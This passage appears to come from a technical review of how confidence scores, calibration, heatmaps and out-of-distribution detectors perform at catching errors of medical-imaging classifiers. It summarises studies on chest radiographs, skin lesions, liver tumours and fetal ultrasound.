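A score can rank errors well and still be badly calibrated. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give identical answers. The first model's confidence in each answer equals the answer's true chance of being right, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second model's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so it is never below 0.9, even for answers that are almost certainly wrong. Both models rank the answers in the same order, so both have a failure-detection AUROC of 0.82.

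The expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions with similar confidence into bins, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The error was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second.

Even when a model is well calibrated overall, the same score can correspond to different rates of disease in different groups of patients. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 0.90 probability of disease and flags them all. Of these, 800 have a common presentation of the disease or of a condition that resembles it, and 200 have an unusual presentation of either.

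| Presentation | Patients | With the disease | Without it | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 776 | 24 | 97% |
| Unusual | 200 | 124 | 76 | 62% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Of the 1,000 patients the model flags with 90% confidence, 900 have the disease, so the score is exactly calibrated. But the flag is wrong for 3% of patients with the common presentation and 38% of those with the unusual one. Patients with the unusual presentation make up a fifth of the group and account for 76 of the 100 errors. A doctor who sees "90%" beside an unusual case should therefore be much less than 90% sure.

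Recalibrating the score would not help, because a formula that uses only the score gives all 1,000 patients the same new number in place of 0.90. To give some of them 97% and others 62%, the formula would also need each patient's presentation as an input.

The 90% also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where half of the patients with this score had the unusual presentation, only 79.5% of everyone with the score would have the disease. The model would be overconfident on average, although it had not changed and was no less accurate for either kind of patient.

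A different confidence score might still separate the two groups. For instance, if the predictions of the networks in an ensemble varied more on unusual cases, that variation would be a useful warning. Experiments are needed to show whether such scores work better than the highest probability.

### Why the simplest score was hard to beat

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six collections of medical images, including chest radiographs, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The scores included ones from ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a second network trained to estimate the probability that the diagnostic model had given to the true diagnosis. None consistently beat the softmax baseline, which is the probability the model gives to the diagnosis it predicts. Ensembles made the predictions more accurate but did not reliably improve how well the scores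 separated the remaining errors from correct predictions.

The scores were useful for detecting errors. All of them, including the baseline, had a failure-detection AUROC above 0.75 on all six collections. But on most collections, a cutoff that falsely flagged 20% of the correct predictions still missed a large share of the wrong ones. In most of the collections, the test images came from the same source as the training images, which should make the task easier.

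Jaeger and colleagues examined why published methods so often seemed to beat the softmax baseline. Four research communities were working on the same problem, but each used its own measures and compared its methods against its own set of competitors. Most tested their scores either without any distribution shift or only on entirely new kinds of object. When Jaeger and colleagues tested the methods together, mainly on everyday photographs and under many kinds of shift, the softmax baseline was the best overall.

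Bungert and colleagues then did the same for biomedical images. They trained models for four tasks and tested them on images with added blur, noise or other corruptions, on images from new hospitals or laboratory batches, and on kinds of lesion absent from the training data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for the softmax baseline, in per cent, where lower values are better.

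| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | New kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

Monte Carlo dropout improved slightly on the baseline overall, for example from 15.3 to 14.9 (lower is better) on unshifted chest radiographs, but no score was reliable everywhere. One method was the best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital. Dropout improved results on brightened chest radiographs and worsened them on darkened ones. A developer who had tested only one of these shifts could easily have chosen the wrong score.

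The skin lesion result is by far the most worrying for a diagnostic model, because the figure rose from an almost faultless 0.5 to 49.3 on the new cases. These were keratoses, scaly growths of which one type counted as benign and another as malignant. The measure combines the model's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score, so much of the rise must come from the model getting more cases wrong. The confidence score did not compensate for those errors, as the best of the nine scores only lowered the figure to 45.5.

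The images suggest why. Many of the new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. A model that has learned to associate these features with cancer will give such a lesion a high cancer score, not the intermediate score of a borderline case, and will be more confident the more the lesion resembles the malignant training cases.

Later work mostly agrees with these benchmarks. Chapagai and colleagues cite Steinmetz, Frouin, Morard and Buvat's large 2026 evaluation on biomedical images under realistic shifts as further evidence that no score consistently beats simple baselines. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that adding a measure of distance inside the network to ordinary confidence did not improve error detection on unshifted images.

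In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) combined softmax confidence with a measure of how typical an image's internal features are for the predicted class. Softmax confidence reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number, so two images that differ greatly inside the network can have the same confidence. Under distribution shift, the combination matched or beat softmax confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, with the largest gains on collections of unusual everyday photographs. It is not yet known whether medical images would show the same gain, but the result is a good reason not to assume that softmax confidence cannot be improved on.

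### Does it help to alter the image?

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) found that, on clean images, a model's highest softmax probability detected errors better than a score for how stable its prediction was under small changes to the image. This held for every family of models tested. The study made six mild alterations to each image, including a small rotation, slight blur and a little noise. The stability score combined the share of alterations that left the answer unchanged with the average change in confidence. For one large group of networks, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the softmax probability, and took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

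They also give a mathematical reason. Let γ be the margin between the highest logit and its nearest rival. If altering the image changes the leading logit by an amount *a* and a rival's by *b*, the rival can overtake it only if *a* + *b* is at least γ. For any two numbers, *a* + *b* is at most √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²), and the square root of *a*² + *b*² cannot exceed the total distance ‖Δ‖ that the logits move. An answer can therefore change only if

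γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The original output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if wrong predictions tend to move further than right ones with the same margin. On clean images, they hardly did. Among images with similar margins, how far a prediction moved distinguished right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Exceptions are possible when something has distorted the original output. On photographs with added noise, a score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the error. But a developer generally needs labelled examples of the fault to benefit from this. Adding the stability measures to confidence improved the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on images with the same noise, but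 by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

Wrong answers can be very stable. Kalita and Singh also trained networks to sort retinal scans into four classes, one of which was drusen, small deposits under the retina. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and 25% of the test scans. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. Correcting for the different class frequencies raised the average share of drusen cases recognised by the convolutional networks from 14% to 53%. The change in disease frequency therefore caused part of the problem, and altering the images could not reveal that change.

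In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated each of 42,918 test chest radiographs from a Boston hospital by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. A separate network, trained on chest radiographs without diagnostic labels, converted each version into a list of 768 numbers. For each radiograph, they added up the distances between the original's list and the lists for its four rotated versions, then divided the radiographs into four groups by this total.

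In the group most sensitive to rotation, the share of disease that diagnostic models found was about 25 to 30 percentage points lower, but their average confidence was highest. One model found 78% of pneumothorax cases in the second most stable group and 54% in the most sensitive one, while its average confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Shu and colleagues conclude that rotation reveals overconfident errors that ordinary scores miss.

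That conclusion is too strong. In the most sensitive group, the same model's average confidence for pleural effusion was 0.906 overall, 0.781 for patients with effusion and 0.915 for those without. These averages imply that only about 7% of the group had an effusion, compared with about a third of the most stable group. The high overall confidence came mostly from patients without effusion, for whom it may well have been justified. For patients with effusion, average confidence was almost the same in the most sensitive group (0.781) as in the most stable group (0.790).

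The models also ranked patients more accurately within the most sensitive group than within the others, but detected less of the disease there at the shared threshold of 0.5. This resembles the result for oedema patients at Stanford, who scored higher than patients without oedema but still below the threshold. Rotation may have identified a group that needs a different threshold. Shu and colleagues did not test whether rotation identifies individual errors better than confidence does.

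### Confidence at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested confidence scores on a much larger scale, using the chest radiograph classifier described earlier and a second model of a different design, a vision transformer. Both were trained on NIH images. The test covered up to 12 findings on each of 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Counting each finding on each radiograph as one decision, there were 303,768 decisions per model.

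Between 47% and 66% of the models' flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site. Confidence, measured as distance from the threshold, separated right flags from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.69. This means that a randomly chosen right flag would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. Distance from the threshold was the best single score in five of the six combinations of model and site. In the sixth, comparing each radiograph with its mirror image worked about equally well.

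Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of wrong ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the original classifier in Hanoi, the share fell from 57% to 42%. Given the number of flags, the discarded half must have contained 412 of the 656 wrong flags, but also 168 of the 504 right ones. Selecting flags by confidence was better than chance, but a doctor who trusted the confident ones would still have been wrong about two times in five.

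Confidence was more informative about missed findings than about flags, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84. Many missed findings scored just below the threshold. The noisy NIH labels may make confidence look less informative about flags than it is, since some flags counted as wrong were probably right. But confidence was also at most modestly informative about flags in Stanford and Hanoi, where the labels came from panels of radiologists.

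A confidence score that measures distance from a threshold depends on where that threshold is set. At Stanford, as described earlier, the original classifier missed all but one of the patients with oedema. When a whole group of patients scores too low for a threshold set elsewhere, those furthest below it can look like the most certain negatives. Reviewing the unflagged images nearest the threshold might have found some of these patients, but discovering that the model missed almost all oedema would have required counting missed cases separately for each finding.

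### Heatmaps

Many products show a heatmap over the image to indicate which areas contributed most to a prediction, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model has relied on the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could be used to detect errors automatically. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. A result of 1 means the heat was no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere, and higher values mean a more plausible map.

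At the NIH, the heatmap measure had an AUROC of 0.484 for the original classifier's flags, no better than guessing. Chapagai and colleagues combined it with confidence and the mirror-image comparison, using NIH data to set the weights. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, adding the heatmap measure improved the AUROC by no more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

In Hanoi, including heatmap plausibility lowered the AUROC by 0.023. Its weight, fitted on the NIH data, was slightly negative because, at equal confidence, flags there with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong a little more often. In Hanoi, plausible heatmaps tended to accompany correct flags, so the weight had the wrong sign. Refitting the weights with local labels did not improve the detection of wrong flags at any site, though it helped somewhat with missed findings.

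Heatmaps fail to warn of errors because they show where the network's evidence came from and are not an independent check on its answer. When the network confidently flags pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it, it has found strong evidence of pneumonia, usually in the lungs, where real pneumonia would be. Also, in the original classifier, adding up the full map gives the finding's raw score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor.

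Other ways to summarise a heatmap might work better, and Chapagai and colleagues did not study how radiologists would use one. But the heatmaps available to radiologists would be imprecise. On Stanford images where experts had outlined the abnormality, the hottest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the original classifier and 38.1% for the transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

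### Calibration from another hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) show in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* that recalibrating a model to make its confidence safer can go wrong when the calibration data come from outside the hospital using it. They trained two networks to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion on 191,027 radiographs from Stanford, and tested them on 1,835 from a Boston hospital. The AUROC fell by about 7 to 13 points. The network that was better at recognising pneumothorax at Stanford was worse than the other in Boston.

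They recalibrated the networks with temperature scaling, a common method that divides every logit by a number *T* before converting it to a probability. A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 moves them away. The networks had been underconfident on the Stanford validation images, so the best *T* for those images was below 1 in all four combinations of network and finding. The team then used these values in Boston.

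| Network and finding | *T* | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.833 → 0.864 | 0.022 → 0.028 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.721 → 0.764 | 0.181 → 0.181 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.049 → 0.046 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.100 → 0.105 |

Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, but the calibration error hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only calibration error would have missed the rise.

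The four increases are weaker evidence than they appear because, with a yes/no threshold of 0.5, any *T* below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, right or wrong. For example, a logit of 1.5 gives a probability of 82%, which becomes 88% when *T* is 0.746. If the networks had been overconfident at Stanford, *T* would have been above 1 and confidence in wrong predictions would have fallen. Whatever the value of *T*, temperature scaling keeps the predictions for each finding in the same order, so it cannot make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

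The experiment shows that a correction suited to one hospital may not suit another. The validation set had only 202 images. At the 3.5% rate that Zhang and colleagues give for Stanford, it would have contained about seven cases of pneumothorax, too few to set *T* with any precision.

Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps agree with those of Chapagai and colleagues. The heat lay mainly on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where DenseNet was correct and highly confident about a pneumothorax, and in all eight of its highly confident false alarms. They suspect a shortcut related to where pneumothorax tended to occur in the Stanford patients. They judged these few maps by eye, so this is only a plausible explanation.

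### Liver tumours that the models missed

The kind of network can affect how confident a model is when it fails. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained a conventional convolutional network, a state-space model (a newer design) and a transformer to outline liver tumours on CT scans. They trained all three on the same 103 patients and tested them on 133 patients from two other collections.

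Kutlu and colleagues counted a result as a complete failure if the outline did not overlap the tumour at all. In these cases, the highest tumour probability that the network gave to any point in the scan averaged between 0.41 and 0.46 for the convolutional and state-space networks, and about 0.98 for the transformer.

The first two networks gave lower probabilities when they failed, but a doctor would not necessarily have noticed. A point is marked as tumour only if its probability is above 0.5, so many of their complete failures were scans with no outline. Without the probabilities, a blank result looks like a healthy liver. The transformer never left a scan blank, but in 26 of the 118 scans in the larger collection it marked only tissue outside the tumour, and in one scan it outlined the spleen. Its training procedure also differed from that of the other two networks, so its design may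 not be the only cause of the difference in results.

Confidence still predicted the convolutional network's errors well. The network failed completely on 34 of the 118 scans, and 28 of these were among the 35 scans with the lowest confidence. Of those 35 scans, 22 were blank, which anyone could have picked out without a score, but confidence also helped to rank the rest. It predicted the transformer's errors less well.

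Averaging the networks' outputs always did slightly worse than using the best single network, because the networks tended to fail on the same patients. Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are right if they fail on the same cases, and the convolutional and state-space networks agreed especially closely. When the transformer confidently outlined the wrong place and the others outlined nothing, the disagreement would at least have been visible.

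The difficult scans had small tumours in common. Patients with less than 5 millilitres of tumour made up 1.9% of the training group and 31.4% of the larger test collection. The networks failed completely on 61% to 76% of these patients, compared with 2% to 7% of patients with more than 50 millilitres.

Confidence did about as well here as in any of these studies, and a confidence score usually carries some information about single errors. Ranking the scans in the liver study by confidence put most of the failed ones near the bottom. But the ranking did not show what kind of tumour the network was missing. Kutlu and colleagues found this by measuring each tumour from an expert's outline and grouping the results by size.

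## Can a model tell that a case is unlike its training data?

Software can often detect that a case is very unlike a model's training data, but it is much worse at detecting smaller differences, such as a new disease that resembles a familiar one. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would miss some of a model's errors, because models also make errors on familiar kinds of patient.

### Measuring distance from the training cases

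Out-of-distribution detection gives each new case a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags the case if the score passes a set level. Many methods calculate this score from the network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the outputs. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case's features lie from the training average, relative to how much they normally vary.

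Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently. In the training images, the first has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. To find a new case's squared distance, we count how many standard deviations each feature is from its average, square the two numbers and add them. A case with features (13, 20) gets 3² + 0² = 9. A case with features (10, 30) gets 0² + 2² = 4, so it is less unusual, even though its second feature is ten units from the average.

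The alarm level depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. If both features follow a bell curve, 95% of familiar cases have a squared distance below about 6. An alarm at 6 would therefore flag 5% of familiar cases and only the first of the two new cases.

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and these tend to vary together. The general formula is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

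where *x* is the list of the new case's features and *μ* is the list of training averages. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair of features varies together. For a classifier, developers usually calculate a separate average for each diagnosis and use the distance to the nearest one.

A standard test sets a detector to accept 95% of familiar cases and measures the share of unfamiliar cases it also accepts. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), one distance-based detector accepted 1% of unfamiliar images from other domains but 81% of those from the same domain as the training images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which used everyday photographs, the best combination of network and detector accepted 64% of unfamiliar images. Hospitals mostly face the harder, same-domain task, since patients with a new disease get the same kinds of scans, such as chest radiographs,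 as the patients in the training data.

### What the theorems rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm could solve this problem in general. In their setup, the algorithm trains only on familiar cases. It is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases in unknown proportions, and has to flag the unfamiliar ones and classify the rest. The problem counts as learnable if, in every situation under consideration, adding training cases brings the algorithm's expected error closer and closer to the lowest that any available rule could achieve.

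In general, an algorithm cannot learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar cases if they overlap with familiar ones. For example, a new viral pneumonia might sometimes produce exactly the same radiograph as a familiar bacterial one. The best rule is to accept this radiograph as familiar if 1% of the patients with it have the new disease, but to raise an alarm if 99% do. The training data contain no cases of the new disease, so they are the same in both situations, and no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

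The proof rests on an equation. Let α be the share of unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues show that the problem is learnable only if

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar cases + α × lowest error on unfamiliar cases.

The two terms on the right can use different rules. A rule that classifies every familiar case correctly and never raises an alarm makes the first term zero, and a rule that always raises an alarm makes the second term zero. The left side must use one rule for both kinds of case. Whatever that rule does with the overlapping images, it is sometimes wrong, so its error is above zero and the equation fails.

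This rules out a guarantee for every situation, but a detector may still work well where few images overlap. Even a complete absence of overlap is not enough for a guarantee, because any training set leaves gaps between its cases, and the unfamiliar cases could lie in any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in all such situations, where α is the fraction of cases that are unfamiliar. If 10% of cases are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, barely below the 10% error from accepting every case.

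Extra assumptions can make the problem learnable again. Fang and colleagues show that, when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn it if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for any training set to cover. If the number of possible training distributions is finite, learning requires a single rule for each distribution that comes close to the lowest error both on the familiar cases and on every kind of unfamiliar case that might appear. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

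Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic, mainly because they relax the definition. In their version, the number of training cases needed may depend on the situation, so it doesn't have to be known in advance. Suppose that every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept only cases within that distance of a training case. It never accepts an unfamiliar case. It rejects many familiar ones at first, but fewer as the training set grows.

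| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Do enough training cases eventually suffice? | Can anyone say in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Familiar or unfamiliar cases thin out gradually, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Familiar cases fill a region without dents or holes | No | No |
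| The same, with no concentration of cases on the region's edge | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the test images happen to have such properties. That is plausible for tests whose unfamiliar images look nothing like the familiar ones. But the ball method requires knowing the size of the gap beforehand, and nobody can measure the gap between known diseases and one that has not yet appeared.

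### Differences that the features do not record

A detector can also fail because the network's features do not capture what makes a case unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify photographs of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

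Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with a network's features by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have done better.

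The Mahalanobis distance did worse than this classifier, largely because it also counted features irrelevant to the difference. Restricting it to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so a developer would have to know which kind to expect.

Confidence scores do not solve this problem, because they are calculated from the same features and measure uncertainty about which familiar label fits best. A familiar photograph that shows several objects can get a low confidence score, and confidence distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence was also about as high on unfamiliar images of striped textures as on familiar images.

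Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. They added a class for "anything else" to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of images from outside its classes reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble became less useful as familiar data increased, because the networks became more confident about the familiar classes without learning anything about unfamiliar ones. Larger networks did better, but even the largest left more than 5% of the error that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

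A detector could instead model how common each kind of image is in the training data and flag the rare ones. But suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with the same spread in both. In a perfect model of the familiar cases, −2 and 2 are equally rare, although only 2 suggests an unfamiliar case. Flagging only high values would work better, but the developer would have to know that unfamiliar cases tend to have high values.

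A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), explains some poor results differently. It found that the supposedly unfamiliar images in one benchmark included a class from the training data, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. It presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, and it found a similar gap between detectors with and without access to unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues used everyday photographs and text, so their percentages may not apply to medical images. Their main argument still applies, because a network can learn to recognise certain diseases without learning the signs of others.

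### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The chest radiograph model that missed many collapsed lungs in patients without a drain had seen such patients in training, so a novelty alarm could not be expected to flag them. Conversely, suppose a new scanner setting makes every image slightly brighter without affecting the model's answers. An alarm would correctly detect the change, but a doctor who rechecked all the images would find no additional errors.

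Distance from the training data can therefore be a poor guide to errors. Shin and Kim tested the Mahalanobis distance as an error detector on 77 sets of altered or unusual photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.81 for one network and 0.42 for another, while ordinary softmax confidence scored 0.85 for both. A score below 0.5 means that, by this measure, the photographs the second network got wrong tended to be closer to its training data than those it got right.

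Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar conflict in fetal ultrasound. Their main network identified which part of the fetus an image showed (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest). They trained other networks on the same images to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. They calculated each network's uncertainty in eight ways and used each result as a novelty score.

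The main network was less accurate on images from a second site, and even less accurate on images from African clinics with simpler scanners. By almost every measure of uncertainty, the scanner network was the best at detecting that these images came from elsewhere. The team then withheld the main network's answers on the most uncertain images and measured its accuracy on the rest. The main network's own uncertainty was generally better than the scanner network's for choosing which answers to withhold.

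The scanner network responds to texture and noise, which differ between machines, but an image from a different machine is not necessarily difficult to interpret. The best detector also depended on what had changed. The main network was by far the best at recognising unfamiliar images that came from the original collection but showed other parts of the fetus. Wong and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs one kind of score to detect changes in its images and another to decide which cases to refer to a doctor.

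### A change that leaves every output the same

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between detectable and harmful changes more directly in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered a chest radiograph model's features in a way that could not affect its answers, then checked which alarms went off.

Suppose a model adds two features to get a disease score. An image with features (3, 1) scores 4. Adding 1 to the first feature and subtracting 1 from the second gives (4, 0), which also scores 4, so the probability and the diagnosis stay the same. The model's null space is the set of all such changes, in which one feature rises by as much as the other falls.

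Any change to the features can be turned into one of these. Take the change (2, 0), which raises the score by 2. The part of it that affects the score is (1, 1), and subtracting that leaves (1, −1). For larger models the formula is

*v*₀ = *v* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁺*Wv*,

where *v* is the original change, *W* contains the weights that turn features into scores, and ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse. In the example, *W* is (1, 1), *WW*ᵀ is 2 and *Wv* is 2, so the formula subtracts (1, 1).

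Badea and colleagues tested two public networks on NIH images. One had been trained on radiographs from Stanford and the other on radiographs from Boston. Each network has 1,024 features and 18 outputs, of which 11 are active. The features can therefore change in 1,013 independent directions, called the null space, without affecting any output. The researchers took the direction in which the features of ordinary images vary most, removed the part that affects the outputs, and added the rest to every image's features at three strengths.

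Their alarms compared groups of 200 images rather than judging single cases. One monitored the features, summarised as 64 combinations, and the other the scores for five findings. Each alarm measured the difference between two groups, then shuffled the images between them 999 times. It went off if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the original.

The feature alarm went off in all six tests (two networks at three strengths), and the output alarm went off in none. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The feature alarm correctly detected a change, but that change could not have harmed a patient through the model's answers. The feature alarm also never went off for a change outside its 64 combinations. *CORE* (2026) describes the corresponding limitation of confidence scores, which depend only on the part of the features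 that reaches the outputs.

The team also altered the images themselves in 30 ways (ten kinds of change at three strengths each). The changes included altered brightness, added noise, blur, rotation and a blank patch in the centre. Across both networks, the feature alarm went off in 97% of the tests and the output alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the features, measured as squared distance, had no effect on the five scores.

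The team next tested whether the size of a signal could predict how much the model had deteriorated, which is one way to estimate accuracy without labels. The main measure of harm was the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). The team fitted each prediction rule on nine kinds of alteration in one network and tested it on the tenth kind in the other. The table gives the prediction error as a multiple of the error from always guessing the average harm, so values below 1 are useful. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

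| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUROC | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probability | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Change in distribution of features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The change in probabilities predicted the Brier score best of the nine signals, but it was worse than guessing the average for the other two measures. The change in features was the best predictor of those two but did not help predict the Brier score. One reason for such differences is that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When the team added the same amount to every patient's raw score, the Brier score rose slightly but the AUROC did not change. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 tests, so some detectable changes were beneficial.

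The rankings in the table are less secure than the null-space result. Both networks had an AUROC (0.733 and 0.714) below the team's preset minimum of 0.75, but the team kept them and disclosed this. Only the Brier comparison was planned as a formal test, and software alterations are not the same as real changes of scanner or patients. The team also went beyond its original plan when it extended the null-space test to all 18 outputs, but the null-space result follows from algebra and does not depend on the networks' accuracy.

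Two further networks of different designs, with AUROCs of about 0.77, gave the same null-space result. With these networks, the feature alarm missed all six changes designed to shift the outputs, while the output alarm caught the four larger ones, so the feature alarm is not always the more sensitive of the two. Badea and colleagues recommend treating a feature alarm as a reason to check the scanner or the image processing, and looking for other evidence before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

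### Where distance does help to find errors

Distance can still add information to a confidence score. Shin and Kim's detector combines the two, giving confidence 70% to 95% of the weight, and it matched or beat softmax confidence in nearly every comparison. To calculate distance, it first removes the 512 combinations of features that vary most, because these mostly repeat what confidence already measures. It then uses the remaining combinations to measure how far the new image is from the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.

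The gains were consistent but small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest confidence scores and from 0.854 to 0.855 for one with better scores. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot detect an unfamiliar image that looks typical of the wrong class, as some of the benign skin lesions described earlier did. They have not tested it on medical images.

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) did use medical images in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They looked for errors in outlines that a model had drawn around the prostate or the hippocampus (a part of the brain) on MRI scans. One of their scores uses only the outline's shape, including its roundness, flatness and greatest diameter. The score is the Mahalanobis distance of that shape from the shapes of correct outlines in the training data.

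Their other scores use features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. One version takes features from the whole image. Another draws the model's outline on the image and takes features only from that area. The table shows how well each score ranked errors within a hospital or collection, measured as the area under its risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking. Values are in hundredths, and lower is better.

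| Score | Prostate | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the whole image | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Features of the outlined area | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the outline | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Best established method | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Features of the whole prostate image mainly reflected what a hospital's scans look like, which is little help in judging whether a particular outline is correct. Focusing on the outlined area more than halved the figure. The established method matches each scan to all the training scans, so it requires access to those scans, and it can fail without warning. The differences between this method and the two outline-based scores were small enough to be due to chance, but with only 86 prostate scans from five sites, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

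Joham and colleagues also show that pooling scans from different sites can make a distance score look better than it is. The average overlap between the model's prostate outlines and the correct ones was 18% at one site and 89% at another, so a score that only distinguishes between sites can rank many of the errors correctly in pooled scans. Some whole-image scores looked better on pooled scans than within sites. Pooling is reasonable for finding the hospitals where the model does worst, but a doctor at one of those hospitals needs to know which outlines to correct. The shape score depends on organs having a predictable shape, so it may not work for tumours.

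## Why does finding systematic errors require categories specified beforehand?

Confidence scores and novelty alarms use only the new case and what the model retained from its training data. But the same training data can come from different situations, and the model will give wrong answers for different patients in each. A model is therefore unlikely to detect its own systematic errors unless someone adds information, such as which hospital each image came from or which categories of patient to compare.

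The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-check uses only the training data and the new cases, which are also all that the prediction uses.
2. Two situations can produce identical training data and identical new cases, but differ in which feature of the image is a reliable sign of disease.
3. A self-check therefore gives the same result in both situations, even if the model is accurate in one and not in the other.

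Premise 1 is true of nearly every score described so far. The softmax probability, ensemble disagreement and Mahalanobis distance are all calculated from the new image and numbers obtained in training. The conclusion follows because a calculation gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Premise 2 still has to be examined, along with how often hospitals are in such a situation in practice.

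### Two hospitals and two features

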